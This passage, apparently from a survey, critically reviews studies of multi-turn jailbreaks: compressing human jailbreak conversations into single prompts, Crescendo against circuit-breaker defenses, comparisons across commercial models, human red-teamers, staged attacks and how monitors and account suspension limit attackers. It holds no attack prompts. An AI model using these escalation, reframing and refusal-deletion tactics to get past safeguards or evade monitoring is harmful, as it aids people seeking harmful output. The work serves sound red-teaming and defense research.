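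In the replays, the attacker's later messages often still worked even though it had written them after reading different replies. The target's replies were new, and it gave some of them without the earlier context. They may have resembled the original replies, since they came from the same model, but the attacker didn't have to read them.

### Turning a conversation into one prompt

Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) went further in *One-Shot is Enough* and removed the conversation altogether. They used 537 conversations in which human testers had jailbroken a model. Their method, M2S (multi-turn to single-turn), puts all the tester's messages into one prompt, using one of three fixed layouts, and leaves out the target's replies.

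The table gives the success rates on four models. The third column shows the range across the three layouts.

| Target | Original conversation | One prompt, single layout | One prompt, best of three layouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 68.2–85.8% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5% | 83.2–88.6% | 95.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1% | 86.8–88.8% | 95.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.0% | 59.2–63.1% | 70.6% |

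Ha and colleagues emphasize the last column, which counts only the most harmful of three replies. That gives the single prompt three chances at a final answer, while the conversation gets one. With a single layout, the average over the four models is 78.5%, compared with 76.8% for the conversations, so the two are about equally effective. On two other collections of conversations, single layouts did from 8.0 points worse to 13.2 points better than the conversations.

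The single prompt uses far fewer target calls than a conversation, one in total rather than one per message. The scoring may also favor it slightly. The judge assessed only the last reply of each conversation, but the reply to the single prompt answers all the messages at once, so harmful material in the answer to an early question can count too.

The conversations were still better at getting the most harmful replies. The judge scored replies from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.25 or higher counted as a success. If only a perfect score counts, the single prompt did worse than the conversation in ten of the 12 combinations of model and layout. On GPT-4o mini, the conversation's success rate by this standard was 31.7%, while the single prompt's was between 15.6% and 22.9%, depending on the layout.

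Ha and colleagues' counts don't support their suggestion that some tactics, such as telling the target to continue from its refusal, lose effectiveness outside a dialogue. Of the 18 conversations that used this tactic, one dropped from a high score to zero when rewritten as a single prompt, and two rose from zero to a high score.

M2S is evidence against two possible explanations for why conversations work. The prompts contain none of the target's own words, so most of these attacks can't depend on those words. The prompts are also shorter than the conversations, averaging 1,096 tokens compared with 2,732, so the attacks don't depend on filling the context with a large amount of text. The attacks seem to succeed mostly because of the attacker's messages, whether those are sent one at a time or all together.

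### Finding an attack and delivering it

The human testers could read the target's replies while deciding what to write, and M2S starts only from the messages they wrote in conversations where the attack succeeded. An attacker may therefore need feedback to find an attack, even if it doesn't need any to deliver the attack once it has been found.

This distinction affects how one should count the budget. M2S needs one target call per attempt, but that count excludes the calls testers made to develop the conversation, including any on failed attempts. One call is the right figure for someone reusing a known attack, but it is far too low for someone starting from nothing.

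M2S also doesn't compare a single prompt with an attacker that adapts. Ha and colleagues reran the original conversations with the human messages fixed, so these were planned conversations. A tester who responded to GPT-4o's actual replies might have succeeded more than 71.5% of the time.

Whether an attacker can reuse an old attack without feedback depends on the target. When Jain and colleagues replayed recorded attacks, 67.2% of trials succeeded on the same target but only 11.8% on others. The human conversations worked much better across models. The testers had developed them against models with added defenses, which may have made them strong enough for ordinary models too. The tasks were also very different from those in Jain and colleagues' benchmark. An attacker facing an unfamiliar target may have to search again, and feedback would then be useful.

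### Crescendo against circuit breakers

The tests described so far changed the text and observed the reply. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) instead examines the target model's internal representations. It compares Llama 3 8B with a version that has circuit breakers, a defense that interrupts the model when it starts to produce harmful text.

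Circuit breakers change a model's internal representations, the lists of numbers it computes for each token. Extra training makes the model's representations of harmful examples differ as much as possible from the original model's, while keeping those of harmless examples nearly unchanged. Each example is a single prompt and its reply.

An automated version of Crescendo succeeded in 54.2% of runs against the model with circuit breakers, while single-prompt attacks on such a model had succeeded only 3.8% of the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues take the gap as a sign that the defense doesn't generalize well to conversations.

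That may be true, but the two figures aren't comparable. The 3.8% comes from the 2024 paper by Zou and colleagues that introduced circuit breakers, and it is an average over a variety of single-prompt attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues chose their own ten requests and wrote their own criteria for success. They didn't measure how often single-prompt attacks succeed on those requests.

The number of calls differs too. Each Crescendo run could have ten turns and ten deletions, for up to 20 target calls. If each call had a 3.8% chance of success, 20 independent calls would succeed at least once about 54% of the time, which happens to match Crescendo's rate. This is only an illustration, since successful runs can stop early and the 3.8% is a rate per attack, not per call. But it shows that repeated attempts could produce a gap this large even if the conversation had no effect.

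It is fairer to compare the two models under the same attack. Crescendo succeeded in 64.2% of runs against the original Llama, so circuit breakers lowered its success rate by 10 percentage points. Two of the ten requests account for most of that drop.

Even these rates are approximate. A language model scored the runs, and the researchers found that its verdicts didn't always match their criteria. They also report 20 runs per request, which should make every rate a multiple of 5%. Their table includes rates such as 7.1% and 55.6%, so the calculation must leave out some runs.

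### How the target represents the conversation

To study why Crescendo works, Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a probe for each model. A probe is a small classifier that takes the model's representation of a token and predicts whether the token belongs to a harmful or a harmless reply. The data consisted of 2,400 harmful and 2,400 harmless pairs, each a single prompt and its reply. They held back a fifth of the pairs for testing and trained the probes on the rest. The probes classified at least 99.7% of the held-back examples correctly.

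The researchers then carried out five successful Crescendo attacks by hand. They kept the final, harmful reply fixed and varied how many of the most recent exchanges the model had in its context. With more exchanges, the probes generally classified fewer of the reply's tokens as harmful. Adding the exchange before the last one usually produced the biggest drop. Since the reply stayed the same, the context must have changed how the model represented it.

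Two further tests examined the role of the target's own replies. In the first, the researchers pasted the whole conversation, including those replies, into a single user message, which removed the markers identifying which parts the target wrote. The probes gave nearly the same results, and the pasted version generally still worked as an attack. In the second, the researchers prevented the final reply from drawing on the target's earlier replies. The share of tokens classified as harmful rose in some conversations but changed much less in others. Replacing the conversation with a direct request consistently raised the share.

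So the content of the target's replies sometimes matters, but labeling them as the target's makes little difference. This is a weaker claim than the original explanation of Crescendo, which gave special importance to text the model had written itself. However, the pasted replies kept the target's wording, so their origin may have been apparent even without the labels.

A more basic limitation is that the probes were trained on single prompts, so they may be detecting some difference between single prompts and conversations that has nothing to do with harm, as Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge. Placing the same harmful reply after an unrelated, harmless chat would help test this. If the probes again classified fewer tokens as harmful, Crescendo's gradual steps wouldn't be the reason. Including failed attacks would also help, because all five conversations were successful attacks.

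### Why the number of turns is misleading

The probe results change as the conversation grows, but successful Crescendo attacks are usually shorter than failed ones when the attacks are automated. In *PSYCHOPASS*, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) collected 7,525 automated Crescendo attacks, with a limit of eight turns. Successful attacks ended after 3.3 turns on average, while failed ones continued to the limit.

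Ozmen and Majumdar represented each message as a point in a space where texts with similar content lie close together, and traced each conversation's path through it. Classifiers that used the shape of the path predicted the outcome with a score of 0.991, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But longer conversations have longer paths, so the classifiers were mostly detecting which attacks had stopped early, which is a result of success and easy to mistake for a cause.

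When the researchers used only the first six turns of conversations that lasted at least six turns, the score fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. The path still contained some information about the outcome, but not much. This comparison leaves out the attacks that succeeded quickly. Only 21.9% of the remaining conversations succeeded, compared with 69.6% of the full set, so the weaker result applies mainly to the harder cases.

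## Tests of commercial models and of human attackers

Researchers who work with open models can edit a transcript, hide replies or delete turns. Tests of commercial models are usually simpler. They compare the success rate of single prompts with that of conversations on each model.

### Cisco's study of 15 closed models

Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, compared single-prompt attacks with multi-turn attacks on 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Both work at Cisco, which sells AI security products. Each model received 2,006 single prompts. The multi-turn test used 6,986 attacks, about 466 per model, and the attacker could adapt its messages from turn to turn.

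Success rates ranged from 2.2% to 64.9% for single prompts and from 7.9% to 88.3% for conversations. These are the results for nine of the models:

| Target | Single prompts | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |
| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
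| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

The models rank very differently on the two tests. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was the fourth most vulnerable model to single prompts and the least vulnerable in conversation. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 were nearly equally vulnerable to single prompts, but GPT-5.4 was more than twice as vulnerable in conversation. Conley and Chang conclude that a single-prompt score is a poor predictor of how vulnerable a model is in conversation.

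The report calls the tests "paired", but only in the sense that every model took both. It doesn't match each conversation with a single prompt that makes the same request. It sorts the single prompts by types of content such as hate speech and profanity, and the conversations by categories such as murder and prompt extraction. A model may therefore do worse in conversation because the requests in that test were different.

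The results for the three Nova models suggest that the tests differ in more than the number of turns. An attacker in a conversation can always open with the best single prompt it knows, so a capable one shouldn't do 26 to 35 points worse than single prompts on the same requests. Either the requests in the conversations were harder, or the attacker wrote weaker messages than those in Cisco's prompt collection. The second explanation is quite plausible, since Cisco's researchers deliberately included prompts with high success rates.

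### Whether the target calls were equal

A single prompt uses one call to the target model. Conley and Chang count the conversation results in "attacks", with about 4.8 attacks per conversation, but don't report how many target calls an attack took. If an attack is one message, the single-prompt and conversation success rates are comparable per call, and the chance that a whole conversation succeeds is higher than the reported rate. If an attack is a dialogue, the attacker had several tries at each request.

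The second reading seems more likely because the report describes an attack as an interactive attempt in which the attacker adapts across turns. Most categories also have exactly five attacks per model, which matches the number of strategies in the main analysis.

In that case, extra tries could explain much of the gap. By the retry formula, about ten independent tries at GPT-5.4's single-prompt rate would match its conversation rate. Gemini 3 Pro would need about seven and Claude Opus 4.5 about five. These are minimums because requests vary in difficulty. Without the number of turns, it is impossible to tell how much of the gap is due to the conversation itself rather than extra tries.

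The comparison of Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning on and off is cleaner because the model and the test were the same. Turning reasoning on halved the attack success rate in conversation.

An outside test of GPT-5.2 also shows how much multi-turn results depend on the set-up. According to VentureBeat, the testing company Promptfoo found an attack success rate of 4.3% at baseline and 78.5% in multi-turn scenarios. Cisco's baseline figure for the same model was similar, at 4.7%, but its multi-turn figure was 55 points lower, at 23.5%.

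### Differences between strategies

Conley and Chang divide the conversations into five strategies. Averaged over all the models, success rates ranged from 20.0% for Crescendo-style escalation to 29.9% for role-play. Within each strategy, the most and least vulnerable models were 80 to 89 percentage points apart. Conley and Chang recommend that developers publish a rate for each strategy, because an overall rate can hide a particular weakness.

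The 80-to-89-point spreads don't support that advice, though it may be good. The models' overall rates were 80 points apart, so the spreads mostly reflect that some models are much weaker than others. Evidence of a hidden weakness would have to come from comparing strategies on the same model, and Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off was weak against all five strategies. Conley and Chang report variation across strategies for some of the safer models, but each model faced only about 90 attacks per strategy. If 12% of attacks on a model succeed, a nine-point difference between two strategies could be due to chance.

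Cisco also has a commercial interest in the result. In its summary of the study, Cisco argues that protection has to move outside the model, to monitoring and other safeguards, and says the findings should inform its product Cisco AI Defense. The success labels came from the company's own testing process, and Conley and Chang did not recheck them. Cisco also states that conversations had succeeded two to ten times as often as single prompts against open models, and that this pattern holds for closed ones. It does for many of them, but the Nova models showed the opposite pattern.

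### Human attackers in 2024

The best-known evidence that conversations defeat defenses built for single prompts comes from tests with human attackers. For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) hired experienced red-teamers to attack four defended versions of Llama 3 8B through a chat interface, using 240 HarmBench requests.

The four defenses were circuit breakers, LAT, DERTA and CYGNET. LAT trains the model against disturbances to its internal representations, and DERTA trains it to refuse even partway through an answer. CYGNET is a closed commercial model.

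| Attack | Circuit breakers | LAT | DERTA | CYGNET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, in conversation | 51.7% | 75.4% | 87.9% | 70.4% |
| At least one of six automated attacks | 8.3% | 10.0% | 68.3% | 0%* |
| PAIR alone | 5.4% | 5.8% | 29.6% | 0%* |

*From an earlier paper by CYGNET's developers, who tested a partly different set of attacks.

In the abstract, Li and colleagues report that people had success rates above 70% on defenses where automated single-prompt attacks had single-digit rates. LAT is the best example, because no single automated attack exceeded 5.8%. CYGNET also fits, but they warn against comparing its figures directly, since the human and automated tests may have used different system prompts. DERTA and circuit breakers don't fit, because automated attacks did fairly well on DERTA, and against circuit breakers people succeeded on only about half of the requests.

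The scoring probably doesn't explain the gap. A human attack counted as a success only if the attacker, a human reviewer and GPT-4o all judged it successful. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4o rejected some replies that people considered harmful, so the human success rates are, if anything, a little low.

### Separating skill from conversation

People had several advantages over the programs besides being able to converse with the target. Most had tested at least three leading models before release. They could set the target's randomness to one of three levels. Up to three people could work on a request, with 30 minutes each and no limit on queries. Successful attacks took 13 to 17 minutes on average, depending on the defense.

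The number of target calls is therefore unknown. The published collection has 2,912 prompts in 537 successful conversations, or about 5.4 each, but it omits any conversations that testers abandoned.

Li and colleagues report that 91.6% of the successes on HarmBench took more than one turn. The testers chose to work this way and nobody asked them to try without a conversation, so the figure doesn't establish that they needed one. The remaining 8.4% of successes amount to about 6% of all requests, which is similar to PAIR's rate on the two harder open defenses. People trying to succeed with one message would probably have done better. Ha and colleagues later packed these conversations into single prompts, which worked about as well as the conversations on four undefended models, so much of the conversations' strength was in the wording.

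The testers' comments show that they used replies both to adapt within a conversation and to plan new ones. Against circuit breakers, one bad reply spoiled the rest of the conversation, so testers had to go back to an earlier point or start again. One tester used a first conversation to learn what set off the defense, then started another with that knowledge. This resembles refining fresh prompts, except that each attempt was a whole conversation.

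Testers also found that LAT rarely complied again after it had refused, while DERTA was easier to persuade. These are only impressions, but they agree with the experiments in which deleting refusals helped the attacker. They also suggest that the effect of target memory, and so the benefit of deletion, may depend on the defense.

### What automated conversation attacks have changed

In 2024, Li and colleagues couldn't include Crescendo in their comparison because its code wasn't yet public, so all six automated attacks they tested were single-prompt attacks.

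Later work allows a rough comparison between automated and human attackers, although the requests and judges differ. Bullwinkel and colleagues' automated Crescendo succeeded in 54.2% of runs against Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers, close to the 51.7% that people achieved. This suggests that success rates of around 50% don't require human skill. X-Teaming and the trained attackers have since exceeded 90% on several commercial models when allowed multiple attempts.

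None of this shows what skilled people add today. Testing that would require four groups, with people and programs each limited to either single prompts or conversations, and the same number of target calls for every group. Li and colleagues proposed part of this test when they suggested that future work limit human testers to one turn. Cost is probably one reason such tests are rare, since Li and colleagues estimate that human red-teaming is orders of magnitude more expensive than automated attacks.

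### Where a conversation succeeds or fails

Most of these studies report a single success rate for a whole conversation. In *AMT-X*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) divided their attack into five stages, from introductory questions to extraction of the full answer. They stopped the attack after different stages and measured how often it had succeeded by then.

They also used two standards of success. A reply met the lenient standard if it was complete, contained real information or gave specific operational detail. It met the strict standard only if all three were true. The tests covered six models with seven requests each, or 42 combinations.

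| Stages allowed | Planned turns | Lenient standard | Strict standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two | 4 | 28.6% | 23.8% |
| First three | 7 | 35.7% | 26.2% |
| First four | 9 | 97.6% | 71.4% |
| All five | 12 | 97.6% | 78.6% |

Nearly all of the increase comes between the third and fourth stages, when the attacker reframes the request as legitimate work. Extra turns alone wouldn't produce such a jump. If the attack had kept succeeding at the average rate of the first seven turns, it would have reached about 43% after nine turns.

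However, stopping early also changed the scoring. Only the checklist for the last stage counts toward success, and a shortened attack reaches that checklist only if the target discloses a lot early. The low rates for the first three stages may therefore partly reflect replies that the judges never scored for harm. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't separate the effect of recasting the request from the effect of the scoring that recasting makes possible.

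On this evidence, the fifth stage did not raise the strict success rate. The three full runs averaged 71.4%, the same as the one run without that stage. The apparent rise to 78.6% comes from comparing that one run with the best of the three full runs.

The gap between the lenient and strict standards is more robust. In the three full runs, the lenient rate was 97.6% to 100% and the strict rate was 66.7% to 78.6%, so about a quarter of the attack's apparent successes were incomplete. Even the strict rate may be too high, because the judges that scored the results had also guided the attacker. Shen and colleagues did not run any rival attack on the same requests, so the study can't show whether AMT-X is stronger than Crescendo or X-Teaming.

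They suggest that limiting conversation length might make such attacks less effective. I doubt that a seven-turn limit would help much in general.

AMT-X spends its early turns on preparation, so cutting its conversations short makes it much less effective, but the median successful conversation in *SEMA-Auto* took only two turns. Shen and colleagues didn't test a turn limit as a defense, and one would also affect ordinary users with long tasks.

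### What developers disclose

Developers now report more about repeated attempts than they used to. An earlier VentureBeat comparison noted that the figures for OpenAI's o1, such as a 6% success rate for harmful text, were for single attempts. Anthropic was already giving rates at several attempt counts. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, an outside test of that model by the security firm Gray Swan found that strong prompt injections had a success rate of 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100.

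Repetition is enough to explain those figures, even if the attacker isn't wearing down its target. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, an attacker would succeed at least once in ten attempts 38% of the time and at least once in 100 attempts 99% of the time, both above the observed rates.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has the most detailed tests. One uses a fixed collection of jailbreak prompts that automated attackers wrote against older models. This favors Astra, because prompts fitted to one model often fail on another, as in Jain and colleagues' replays. A second test uses attackers that read Astra's replies and adjust their strategy over several turns. OpenAI plots how often the model resists all n attempts. This measure is close to ASR@B, with conversations as the unit instead of target calls.

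In OpenAI's automated prompt-injection tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of individual queries, compared with 96.23% for the previous model. OpenAI also reports results on 1,810 prompt-injection attacks that Gray Swan had selected in advance, where the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeded was 8.5%, down from 27.0%. The two rates can't be compared directly because the first is per query and the second is per scenario.

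Anthropic gives its automated attackers many more tries. The agency Digital Applied (2026), citing the Claude Fable 5 system card, reports that adaptive attacks on coding agents succeeded 0.41% of the time, with 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% is the share of attempts that succeeded, the share of scenarios with at least one success may be far higher, as it was for Claude Sonnet 5.

| Test | Attempts reported | Does the attacker use replies? | Can a reader isolate the value of feedback? |
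|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra: fixed jailbreak prompts | One per prompt | No | No, the test has no feedback |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra: conversation attackers | A range of attempt counts | Yes | No, more attempts also mean more tries |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra: Gray Swan injections | 1, 10 and 15 | No, the attacks are preselected | No, the test has no feedback |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5: attacks on coding agents | 200 per scenario | Yes | No, the rate combines feedback with repetition |

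These tests also don't separate the effects of the two uses of feedback, because none of them changes only the information given to the attacker or only the conversation history given to the target.

Anthropic also tests harmful requests separately in single prompts and in conversations. In its September 2026 card, it reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did, but performed about as well as Mythos 5 in conversations. This is a small example of Cisco's finding that the two scores don't always rise and fall together.

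Google DeepMind (2025) describes an automated system that constantly attacks Gemini with indirect prompt injections. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses before outsiders do. Comparing the results with OpenAI's or Anthropic's would require a success rate at a stated attack budget.

Two developers' rates can still be hard to compare at the same number of attempts. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a rate of 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 after 15 attempts on a Gray Swan test of prompt injection. Astra's rate is higher, at 8.5%, but the two figures may come from different selections of attacks, and the safeguards around each model also affect the result.

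### What calls and turns cost in use

*Fair ASR* counts target calls so that very different attacks can be compared on one scale. This works well in a laboratory, but on a live service the cost of 90 calls also depends on whether they are 90 separate prompts or a few long conversations.

Across an account, separate prompts stand out more than adapting within one conversation. A monitor that checks one conversation at a time covers only a single attempt, but the account accumulates dozens, and the service may also limit how fast they can arrive. OpenAI describes using context from several conversations, treating accounts it considers higher-risk more strictly, and running detection offline. According to the Astra card, the model is also trained to refuse more when OpenAI has flagged the user.

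The retry formula assumes that the attacker can make all its calls at the same success rate, which is no longer true under these measures. If a prompt works 2% of the time, 90 tries have an 84% chance of succeeding at least once. But if each failed try also has a 5% chance of getting the account suspended, the attacker has at most about a 29% chance of succeeding before suspension, no matter how many tries it plans to make.

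A long conversation can spread a harmful request over messages that may each look harmless. A filter that checks each message separately could miss the request, but a single monitor can check the entire conversation, including any refusals and the direction of the questions. Shen and colleagues point out that operators may also cap the number of turns or flag unusually long sessions. Which kind of attack is harder to carry out therefore depends on whether the operator reviews messages, conversations or whole accounts.

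Published jailbreak rates often leave out the difficulty that a product's safeguards add for attackers. OpenAI tested Astra's resistance to jailbreaks without the classifiers that protect the public service, and states that the results measure only one layer of its defenses. In some products, the safeguards also change which model the attacker is talking to. When the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 detect cybersecurity use, Anthropic's system switches to Claude Opus 4.8, so what an attacker learned from Fable 5's replies may no longer apply.
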